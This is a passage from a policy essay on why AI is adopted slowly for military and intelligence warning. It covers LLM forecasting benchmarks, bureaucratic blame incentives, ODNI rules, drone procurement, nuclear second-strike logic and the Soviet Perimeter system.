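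In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Brenner uses the Cuban missile crisis to show the danger of relying on the past. American spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk of flying there. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles on the island, since it had never done anything like that before. A system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Brenner argues that artificial data would not correct it, because they imitate the historical record. If so, this is a serious problem for the last phase of the SCSP and Turing plan.

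Brenner also cites a paradox named after the scholar Michael Handel. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Warning differs from most forecasting because the defender's forecast can affect what the attacker does. As Brenner puts it, carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining, but governments adjust to one another's moves. An attacker who could work out what the defender's software treats as improbable would have a better idea of where surprise was possible. Many models are for sale or free to download, so an attacker could rehearse a deception against a similar model before trying it.

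Brenner adds that surprise would become more likely if all of a government's AI systems came to agree. Two language models trained on much the same text are a poor equivalent of the two kinds of sensor used in missile warning, because a false story planted widely enough could fool both models.

These arguments show that surprise will continue, but not that relying on machines would lead to surprise as often as relying on people. Human analysts made the mistake about Cuba. Brenner also discusses closed minds and politicised intelligence, human failings that AI might neither reduce nor worsen. Whether software does better than analysts has to be measured, and there is now some evidence.

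### How well do current models forecast?

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

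Other forecasting contests have had similar results. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters in a separate Metaculus series were ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

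The main dispute is about what such contests measure. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts made in 2024 by people working largely alone, and that it contains few novel geopolitical questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its human baseline is getting old. Many of the questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had clearly beaten the price they were given. Analysts watching for a secret attack would seldom have a useful price to start from.

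A good average score is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict rare events. If attacks came on one day in 1,000, a forecaster who put the chance of attack at zero every day would miss every attack and still have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001.

Tests on armed conflict come closer to warning. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older language models whether deaths in 22 countries would rise by more than 30% over the coming month. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the conflicts that English-language media cover least. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, and missed five real escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical formula using eleven figures on recent violence did better overall than either model. The models were at a disadvantage in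 the main test because they got only the country's name and the dates, but giving them recent counts of violent events made most of their results worse.

The formula caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, but fewer than a quarter of its alarms for those countries were correct. Nemkova judged the forecasters mainly by a score that rewards both catching events and avoiding false alarms. On the least-covered conflicts, predicting escalation every time scored slightly higher than the formula. An agency that chose its software by that score might buy a program that always predicts escalation.

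Even these tests are easy in one respect, because escalation is common in them. The test set of *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) covers five countries at war, and 21% of its cases escalated. The paper labels some cases "deceptive" because violence dipped just before the forecast period, not because anyone was trying to fool the model.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test on a real outbreak of war. The researchers gave several models the news published before 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, and asked what would happen next. The models' answers generally indicated that war was close but differed over the talks then under way in Geneva, where mediators were reporting progress. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight and interpreted the American build-up largely as a bargaining tactic,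 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the build-up had created its own momentum.

This is encouraging for AI, with some reservations. The researchers chose their questions after the war had begun, and one question for 27 February mentioned the American operation by name. Newspapers had also reported the build-up for weeks, so the models did not have to uncover a secret. Li and colleagues also found that the models were less reliable on political signals than on economics and logistics, which matters for warning because political signals are the easiest for a government to fake.

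Greater capability may even make some forecasts worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models by asking for a range of likely values in series whose growth accelerates and may suddenly reverse, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. On long-range forecasts, the more capable models did worse because they extended the growth too far. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that Brazil's inflation might stabilise, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Scoring the forecasts as simple yes-or-no predictions hid the problem. None of the data came from military crises, but many crises also build quickly and then subside. If the finding applied to them, the models would tend to predict continued escalation when it was about to stop, which would produce false alarms.

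### Which obstacles would better models remove?

Better models have already made cost less of a problem. The Hindustan Times reported that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an intelligence service could afford daily forecasts on countries that no analyst has time to follow. It would still have to pay for secure computers and access to secret data, so the SCSP and Turing estimates are not obsolete, but the models themselves are now a much smaller part of the cost.

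Data scarcity has also become less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2025. A general language model doesn't need thousands of labelled examples of wars. It has learned from histories, military doctrine and newspapers, and can reason about a situation that has no close precedent. The Iran test suggests that this works at least some of the time. But there have been too few surprise attacks for an agency to establish how often a model would predict one, however good the model is.

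Predicting the effects of a response is harder than estimating whether an attack is likely. A government that receives a warning wants to know whether reinforcing the border would deter the enemy or provoke it. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that about a year earlier, researchers had found AI markedly worse at such "if" questions. Experts thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best human forecasters. Very long-range forecasts remain untested because not enough time has passed to check them.

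Better models help both sides of a deception. An attacker could use them to produce more convincing stories, and a defender could use them to compare more sources and notice that a story doesn't fit. It is unclear who gains more. Brenner expects that even a machine with human-level intelligence would have its own biases, could be surprised, and would argue persuasively for its mistakes. That seems right, though an agency could still prefer the machine if it made fewer mistakes than human analysts.

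Better models will not make attacks less rare or remove the need to decide how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. These are strong reasons not to let an alarm trigger a response on its own, but weaker reasons not to use AI to read reports or count launchers, where an analyst can check the result. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends something similar for forecasting in general, as an addition to analysts' established methods. An agency that refuses to use AI even for tasks analysts can check must have reasons other than the mathematics of rare events.

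## How do careers, culture and procedure slow adoption?

Many of those reasons lie in how armed forces and intelligence agencies promote people, divide up work and approve equipment. But these practices slow down most new technologies, and the US Department of Defense still adopted Maven for targeting. Bureaucracy in general can't explain why warning is behind, so the explanation has to include something that slows adoption more for warning than for targeting.

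### Where military change comes from

Political scientists disagree about whether armed forces change because outsiders make them or because insiders want to. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* takes the first view. According to Small Wars Journal, Posen found that innovation comes mostly from civilian leaders. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports his related argument that armed forces adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty, including about whether civilians will intervene. Learning systems add uncertainty because nobody can trace their errors. On this theory, a warning organisation would keep its fixed-rule software until a president or defence secretary forced it to change.

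Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1994) argued that armies and navies can respond to a new strategic situation, and that change comes from competition within each service. In an earlier essay, which Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) revisits, Rosen argued that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime and often takes decades, because senior officers have to protect the new idea and create long-term careers for the mavericks who pursue it. If Rosen is right, an order to use AI for warning would achieve little until officers could reach high rank by doing it well.

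The Northern Command experiments fit Rosen's account fairly well. A general sponsored them, and early warning dropped out of the reported results after the series moved to another office. But the department's leaders ordered that move, so Posen could also cite the case as an example of outsiders deciding what a military works on.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explains the speed of change by adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational change a military needs to use a new technology at scale. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019) adds his distinction between sustaining technologies, such as software that scans surveillance footage, and disruptive ones, such as an autonomous system for managing a battle. His example of a service resisting a disruptive technology is the US Navy's refusal to turn the X-47B, an experimental drone,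 into a regular programme. For warning, the theory predicts that software which filters out false missile tracks will spread quickly, because crews keep their jobs and authority, and that software which decides whether to warn will spread slowly. The rapid adoption of image recognition is consistent with this. Northrop Grumman's track filter fits less well, because it would disturb few jobs but was still in development in 2024, although it may just take time to build.

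The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that to gain a military advantage, a state must spread a technology through its forces, not just invent it. A small number of specialised crews handle missile warning, so one successful programme could reach most of them. But strategic warning involves analysts across 18 American agencies, so even an excellent tool at one agency would help little unless the others could run it too. All 18 agencies use the CIA's AI tool Osiris, but only for unclassified material.

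Agencies also fight over budgets and roles, as the US Air Force and Navy did in 1948 over nuclear bombers. War on the Rocks argues that such bureaucratic politics matters most in calm periods, when career staff are carrying out policy and dividing scarce money. It matters least in a crisis or when a decision concerns the use of force, because presidents then take charge. Agencies buy and install warning systems in calm periods, when bureaucrats have the most influence. A president could demand better software during a crisis, but there would be no time to install it.

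None of these theories shows that slow adoption is a mistake. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI succeeds because of favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. An organisation that holds back may have judged its situation correctly.

### The arithmetic of blame

These theories describe organisations, but a particular official has to approve each system, and that official has a career to think about. Suppose the official gains credit b if the system works and suffers blame L if it fails, and let r be the chance that it works. Approval brings r × b in expected credit and (1 − r) × L in expected blame. The official comes out ahead only when:

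r > L / (b + L)

If blame and credit are equal, a system that works slightly more often than not is good enough. If blame weighs 50 times as much as credit, r must exceed 50/51, or about 98%. The formula has the same form as the threshold for giving a warning, but it includes only the consequences for one person's career, not those for the country.

"Works" here means that the system gets through the official's time in the job without a failure that anyone notices, which is a demanding standard. The imaginary detector that gives a false alarm about once in 27 years has about a 90% chance of giving none during a three-year posting. If every false alarm brought blame, an official who needed a 98% chance of having none would reject this detector and wait for one that gave a false alarm about once in 150 years.

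Warning makes L large because a false alarm could put nuclear forces on alert, and a missed attack could kill thousands of people and lead to a public inquiry. It also makes b small because nothing happens when a warning system works on an ordinary day, so its sponsor has no success to point to. Maven's sponsors can report higher usage every month and count the targets it has processed. Because of that difference, adoption could be faster in targeting even if the officials in both fields were equally cautious.

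Nobody has measured b and L, and the ratio of 50 is only an illustration, but insiders describe a lopsided ratio. A former American intelligence official wrote in Just Security in 2021 that the government rarely distinguishes big failures from small ones, and that those accountable can lose their reputation or promotion and even face personal liability. In a second Just Security essay, *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, the same writer says that field officers learn to manage risk because they can't avoid it, while headquarters staff who handle budgets and purchasing can avoid innovation altogether, and many do. *Promotion Policies Stagnant, Study Says*, published by AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, reports a similar complaint from an Army War College study, which found that the Army's promotion policies made it worse at tolerating mistakes and learning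 from them.

The inequality may also explain why agencies run so many pilots. A pilot earns its sponsor some credit for innovation at almost no risk, because no leader relies on the output. Daily use exposes the sponsor to much more blame and brings only a little more credit.

Blame can also push officials towards adoption. If an official expects blame M for turning the system down, the threshold falls to (L − M) / (b + L). With b at 1, L at 50 and M at 10, the threshold drops from 98% to about 78%. M is usually close to zero, since few outsiders know which tools an agency has rejected. It rises after a missed attack, when investigators ask what the agency could have known. Just Security recounts that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies guarded information from one another even though written policy allowed them to share it. The attacks began to change this, but slowly.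 The agencies started building a shared computing system in 2011 and had not finished it ten years later.

The same failure can also produce more procedure. According to National Intelligence University research, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring reviews of analysts' work. Analysts who remember both the missed attack and the estimate, which was a kind of false alarm, have reason to want every judgement documented.

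### Rules for analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, turned that law into rules. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must explain what makes them uncertain, describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. They must also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce their risk of being wrong, a rule that seems aimed directly at the incentive in the inequality.

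A language model can write a paragraph with all these features, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Also, when an agency switches to a newer model, the estimated chance of an attack may change even though no new intelligence has arrived, and the analyst would have to justify that change to the reader.

The standards also require analysts to express probability in a fixed set of terms, such as "likely" for 55–80%. The lowest term covers 1–5%. Suppose a model estimated that the chance of an attack tomorrow had risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. That hundredfold rise might be the most important news of the day, but both figures are below the bottom of the scale.

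ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* also requires source references to let readers discover and retrieve the evidence. An analyst who uses a model to find a report can meet this rule by citing the report. The rule is harder to meet when the conclusion comes from a faint pattern across 10,000 reports, none of which supports it alone. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial data, including AI services, according to Federal News Network. But in 2026 The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* still listed sourcing and confidence among the practical problems analysts faced with AI.

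That article also describes how a machine may find links between reports in seconds, but the analyst may then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, colleagues to validate the sources and managers to approve the text. A day's wait matters little when a warning comes three months ahead, as it did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it would use up much of the "days of advanced warning" that Northern Command hoped to gain.

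These checks are meant to catch errors, so removing them would be a poor way to benefit from AI. But a contributor to The Cipher Brief warns that they can become a formality with little connection to the mission. The contributor wants new standards that cover the data given to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. AI could also help analysts comply, for example by testing a conclusion against many rival explanations, which used to take a lot of work.

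### Secrecy, data and jobs

Unlike most commercial users of AI, intelligence agencies must guard against models revealing classified material. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all the American agencies, covers models that might reveal such material after being exposed to it. By default, anything these models produce must carry the highest classification and tightest restrictions of all the material they were exposed to. Staff may choose a different marking if existing guidance supports it.

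If a model has read a year of newspapers and one intercepted message that only 50 people may see, its summary of the newspapers would start out restricted to those 50 people. A model that reads more secrets may be better at connecting them, but fewer people can receive the result. This is especially a problem for warnings, which have to reach someone who can act. An agency could run a separate model for each compartment (a body of secrets that only people with special permission may see), but then no model would have all the evidence.

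The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure* points out that a model may also leak secrets, because it may have access to sources its user is not allowed to see and reveal them in a summary. Keeping models on separate networks reduces this risk but creates more work. At an event that ClearanceJobs reported in January 2026, two CIA officials told suppliers not to assume that a product that works on ordinary networks will work on classified ones, which have no internet connection. Agencies can overcome this, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did when it put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*.

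Data ownership is partly a matter of secrecy and partly one of power, because information is easier to protect if few people have it, and those who have it gain influence, as Just Security observes. Some of the data are also in poor condition. The manager of an Army AI project, quoted by Steckler, said in 2024 that the Army's data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". War on the Rocks reported in 2019 that Chinese leaders had long complained of "information islands", and that officials withheld data that might incriminate lower-level colleagues. That report was about the Chinese state in general, but a warning system that relied on such data would have the same gaps.

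The evidence that analysts fear for their jobs is indirect. In AFCEA's *Experts Urge Faster Tech Adoption in U.S. Intelligence*, William Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project predicted that the layers of people who review and edit intelligence reports would soon be obsolete or nearly so. Those people now help decide whether a machine-written draft is good enough. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has promised that AI will not replace analysts or do their thinking for them, which suggests that the agency expects them to worry. Israel Soong, the CIA's deputy chief AI officer, told the January event that the agency's biggest barriers to AI were culture and talent, ahead of technology. His remedy is to train officers who already know the mission, and the agency now awards a badge for learning about AI.

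### The Carnegie study of drones

Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment is the fullest recent account of what slows military AI in the United States. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study and drew on experience in the Army and on interviews with people in the department, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. The study sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups. The last column of this table compares them with the needs of warning software.

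| Barrier | Example from drones | Does it apply to warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry much computing power | Weight doesn't matter, but scarce data do |
| Cultural inertia | Pilots treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Yes |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one weapon | Yes |
| Political obstacles | Congress kept an old drone the Air Force wanted to retire | Partly; Congress also funds warning |
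| Industrial challenges | American factories depend on Chinese parts | Mostly no, apart from computing capacity |
| Testing and evaluation | Years of trials before approval | Yes, and real attacks are unavailable for tests |
| Integration | Units lacked training and doctrine | Yes |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Less so for software that only informs |

The Army's slowness to team drones with helicopters is an example of culture delaying adoption. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the officer who commanded the helicopter brigade said this raised the missions' success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army did little with such pairings until 2014, when it began teaming Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, mainly to give helicopter pilots another view. Shadows took a long time to launch and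 couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and their controls added work for crews who were already overloaded. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. Officers had few ways to report that it was failing, and the Army rewarded those who persisted. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it was still publishing papers praising the Shadow in 2024, months after announcing the programme's end. The same incentive that delays adoption can also delay cancellation, because an official who stops a programme admits a failure. In warning, late cancellation may be more dangerous than late adoption. Crews who distrusted the Shadow could leave it at home, but a president would have no easy way of knowing that crews had stopped trusting an official warning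 tool.

The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost under $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. The programme had no budget of its own, to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. Its money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office was then responsible for the Switchblade as an aircraft and another for it as a munition. Steckler also blames weak manufacturing, which would not hold back software.

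The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it doesn't measure how much delay each one causes. Steckler interviewed people who build, buy or fly drones, and the study doesn't cover missile-warning crews. Its cases are mostly failures, but in the one quick success, a small company won a contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

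Steckler expects software to be easier to build and scale than drones, but to face similar problems of trust and integration. One incident in the study is close to the case of AI for warning. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The account is second-hand and doesn't specify what the software did. But the update didn't have to be manufactured and had already reached the ship, so the last obstacle was the captain's judgement about the risk. The blame inequality describes this situation, although the captain also had the crew's lives to consider.

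Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks. Drones differ from warning software most in how users learn whether to trust them. If a type of drone doesn't work, soldiers find out within days, lose only a cheap machine, and stop using that type. A warning crew might wait decades to find out that its software misses attacks.

### How testing and approval work

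Someone has to secure funding before testing starts. Just Security describes a three-year intelligence budget cycle that requires early certainty about cost, schedule and requirements. This suits satellites better than software that changes every few months. In 2019, War on the Rocks cited a figure showing that the Department of Defense took more than seven years on average to get from a concept to a first usable capability. The department has since abolished its slow process for setting joint requirements, but Steckler thinks this may leave companies less sure what to build.

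American law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. These tests follow earlier ones during development, and a system may need testing again after each major software update. Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to RAND figures that Steckler cites.

Intelligence agencies have their own procedure for AI. Under the 2025 ODNI directive, it runs roughly as follows:

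1. An office proposes a use, and the agency checks whether the rules cover it. They exempt most uses of free public tools that the agency hasn't modified, as well as trials that only help it to decide what to buy.
2. The agency assesses the risks, including those to privacy and civil liberties. It also has to document the training data and confirm that their use is lawful. It can waive a minimum safeguard but must normally report the waiver within three days.
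3. The agency decides whether the model is suitable for that particular use. Reusing it for something else needs another decision.
4. Security officials decide whether the system may run on a given network, which must have approval for the most secret data the model handles or could reveal. This is accreditation.
5. The agency enters the model in a central registry.
6. After installation, the agency keeps testing for unexpected changes in performance and audits the system periodically. It must give 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

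The procedure is sensible, but accreditation is no substitute for testing, because a system can be secure against hackers and still give bad warnings. The directive lets each agency decide how well a system must perform. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises a law that requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards based on risk.

### Which delays find faults?

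A delay is useful if people use it to look for faults and could change their decision based on what they find. One example is THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose maker won the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995. The system failed for years, and the manufacturer eventually told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army didn't field THAAD until 2008, but earlier deployment would have meant relying on interceptors that missed.

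The Switchblade shows the opposite error. Replicator fielded it fairly quickly, but its early tests had not prepared it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine. Longer testing would have helped only if the testers had thought to include such jamming.

The Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, is harder to classify. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew about a year later. After six more years of development and assessment, the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, grounded it for months after accidents in 2020, and decided in 2024 to get rid of it. The extra years of work evidently didn't uncover every fault, though they may have uncovered some.

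During other delays, nobody learns anything about the system, because the proposal is waiting for the next budget or for two offices to work out which of them is responsible for it. Repeated security reviews are nearly as wasteful if each agency examines the same software in the same way. ODNI is building a central repository so that agencies can reuse one another's security approvals, according to ExecutiveGov. This should save time at little risk, as long as nobody treats a security approval as evidence that the software is accurate. A model that summarises trade statistics well for one agency could still be poor at judging whether troops are about to attack.

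Unlike a delay without testing, a test that finds no fault should increase confidence in a system, provided the test was hard enough for a bad system to fail. Repeating it soon adds little unless the software, the data or the adversary has changed. With AI, at least one of these usually has, so a single long review before installation is a poor safeguard. The agency may finish with detailed results for a model that is two generations old.

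Running new software alongside the old would avoid some of this. Crews would keep relying on the existing system while testers recorded the new one's alerts without passing them on. The trial would reveal false alarms and software faults at little risk to the country or to the official who approved it. Testers would still learn almost nothing about whether the new software would miss an attack unless one happened during the trial. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe rejected waiting for a "risk-free approach" to new technology. Officials will believe this when they see a colleague promoted despite having approved a reasonable system that failed.

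## Why do political leaders keep people in nuclear warning?

The leaders of nuclear-armed states are cautious for different reasons than the officials who approve software. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether to fight a nuclear war, and nearly all their promises about AI and nuclear weapons protect their control over that decision. They have promised much less about the use of AI to detect an attack and judge what it means.

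### Control over the gravest decision

The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that national leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. A president who would not let software choose a Supreme Court justice is unlikely to let it decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. The commentator thinks that even planning to rebuild the command system to allow this would end a democratic politician's career, and cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". That figure is about information in general, so it is indirect evidence, but the idea seems unlikely to attract voters.

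Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict. A leader who has set up an automatic response can't wait for a second report, telephone the other side, or conclude that a single explosion was an accident. In theory, an automatic response might deter an enemy better, because the enemy couldn't hope that the leader would hesitate, but the leader would give up the chance to stop. Some generals also prefer to keep people involved. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then headed the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command, said of the plan to give the new B-21 bomber a crew, "I like the man in the loop".

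None of this is a reason to keep people watching the satellite data. No president does that work, and one who cares about control might want software to do it faster. Horowitz points out that recognizing a launch sooner could restore some of the decision time lost to faster missiles, so that a leader could deliberate instead of reacting. But a leader who learns of an attack only from a machine has already lost some control. That loss is harder to notice than a machine firing a missile, and voters are unlikely to punish a leader for it.

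### The second-strike hypothesis

All leaders want control, so this motive can't explain why some states might automate more than others. Horowitz's explanation is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed.

A government that believes a surprise attack could destroy most of its weapons, or kill everyone with authority to use them, must either launch before the warheads land or arrange for retaliation without its leaders. Software that saves minutes, or that still works when the leaders are dead, is attractive to such a government even if somewhat unreliable. A government whose submarines would survive any attack gains little from the same software and still runs the risk of an accident.

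Horowitz makes the argument in words, but a simple inequality shows how it works. Let a be the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year, and s the chance that the country could retaliate afterwards without automation. Let V be the value its leaders place on being able to retaliate, C the cost of an accidental launch, and e the yearly chance that automation causes one. If automation would make retaliation certain, it looks worthwhile to them when:

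a × (1 − s) × V > e × C

Automation makes a difference in one attack out of 100 if s is 99%, and in 50 out of 100 if s is 50%. Leaders in the second case would accept fifty times the risk of an accident if they weighed everything else in the same way as leaders in the first. The gap may be wider, because leaders of a vulnerable country may also think an attack is more likely.

Horowitz applies the hypothesis to four countries and makes no prediction for China.

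| Country | Its position, according to Horowitz | Expected interest in risky automation | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Confident in its second strike | Low | Senior officials are cool towards AI in core nuclear tasks |
| Russia | Sees its conventional forces as inferior, so may rely on nuclear weapons sooner | Higher | Interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers |
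| Pakistan | May see itself as highly vulnerable | Higher | Very little |
| North Korea | May see itself as highly vulnerable | Higher | Very little |
| China | No prediction | No prediction | Moves towards launch on warning, and a statement on human control |

The American and Russian cases fit the explanation, but Horowitz already knew about them when proposing it. The Russian evidence also concerns delivering weapons rather than warning. It is mainly about Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, and Horowitz notes that people dispute how close it is to deployment. Russia might want such a weapon simply to get around missile defences. Pakistan and North Korea would be better tests, but outsiders know the least about them.

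The hypothesis leads to conflicting predictions about China. AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads against 3,700 for the United States, and Horowitz notes that Chinese missile submarines must pass through known chokepoints, where an enemy could try to track them. Both facts suggest that China has reason to worry. But Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported an American estimate that China would probably have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. A larger force should make Beijing more confident and so less interested in risky automation, while its move towards launch on warning should make automation more tempting.

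The hypothesis would be weaker if the United States had let software alert the president without a crew checking the data while it was still confident in its submarines. It would also be weaker if China automated its warning further as its forces became harder to destroy, or if Pakistan and North Korea kept people at every step for decades after they could have automated. The fact that Pakistan and North Korea have not automated yet means little, because they may lack the sensors and data. Researchers would also have to measure a state's confidence separately from its use of AI, because the hypothesis could never be proved wrong if they inferred low confidence from automation.

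Shanahan warns that an adversary's AI could also weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate, by finding its mobile launchers or submerged submarines. Horowitz is more doubtful, because a launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives, and watching the oceans would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries as well as better software. But fear of a rival's progress in hunting submarines could lead a state to automate its own warning before anyone had shown that such tracking worked.

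### Would an autocrat trust a machine or an officer?

Autocrats don't risk losing an election, but they have more reason than elected leaders to fear their armed forces. Horowitz shows that this fear could lead to either more or less automation.

A ruler who wants to keep all military power in one place may refuse to share it with a machine. An AI Frontiers commentary uses China as its example. Under the country's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. The commentary argues that Beijing wants AI so it can direct military operations more closely from the capital, and therefore wants machines that follow the leader's orders.

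But officers can disobey, and many autocrats already promote them for loyalty over skill to make a coup less likely. Horowitz gives the example of a fighter squadron, whose pilots could attack the regime. A few loyalists at a central post could operate uncrewed aircraft instead. With nuclear weapons, an autocrat may worry that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime would refuse to launch, and may want as few people as possible involved in carrying out a launch order.

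These two tendencies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. An autocrat could consistently want a machine that carries out orders, which increases the autocrat's power, and refuse one that judges whether an attack is under way, which takes some of that power away. Warning falls between these tasks. In 1983, a Soviet officer rejected a satellite alarm and reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. A democratic government might regard such independence as a safeguard, but a ruler who fears disloyal officers might prefer to see the machine's output directly.

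The effect of regime type is difficult to separate from that of second-strike security. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russia and North Korea are both autocracies and, on Horowitz's account, less secure than the United States. Britain and France are more useful for comparison, since they are democracies with small arsenals and both have promised human control. But much of their force is on submarines that are hard to find, so the second-strike hypothesis would also predict that they keep human control.

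### Perimeter as a test

The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest any state is publicly known to have come to automating the order to retaliate. Horowitz describes how it worked according to most accounts:

1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It notified the Soviet General Staff, the country's military leadership, and waited for a reply.
3. If none came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders.
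4. It fired communication rockets to tell commanders on watch to launch at the United States.

Horowitz cautions that there is disagreement about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some of the account rests on interviews from 1990 and 1993 with Andrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, and Viktor Surikov. Under the four steps above, commanders would still have had to carry out the order, and they might have refused, although the name Dead Hand suggests a machine that fires by itself.

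Perimeter was partly a communications system for use if commanders had to act, and the United States had something similar. In the American system, a person had to activate an Emergency Action Message, and automation then sent the launch order to commanders in the field. The main difference was that a machine could start the Soviet process. This was a real delegation, but it took effect only when the General Staff had stopped answering, so Soviet leaders could approve it without giving up any control while they lived. Perimeter is therefore consistent with the claim that leaders keep the decision for themselves, but it refutes the stronger claim that no government would consider letting a machine start the process.

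Perimeter supports the second-strike hypothesis only if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that the command will survive. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so the greater danger was that an attack would leave nobody to order their use, rather than destroy them all. The United States faced the same danger and relied more on people, with a line of succession to the presidency and airborne command posts. The Soviet preference for a machine might reflect an autocracy's distrust of its officers, but the final system gave those same officers the authority to launch.

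If the Soviet Union never fully deployed Perimeter, the engineers may have failed to make it work, or the leaders may have decided they didn't want it. The second explanation would be good evidence for the control motive, but the public record doesn't establish which is right.

A backup of this kind could make leaders less dependent on warning. If they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths, they could wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching within minutes. This would reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm but add the risk that the backup would mistake some other disaster for an attack while communications were down.

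### What governments have promised

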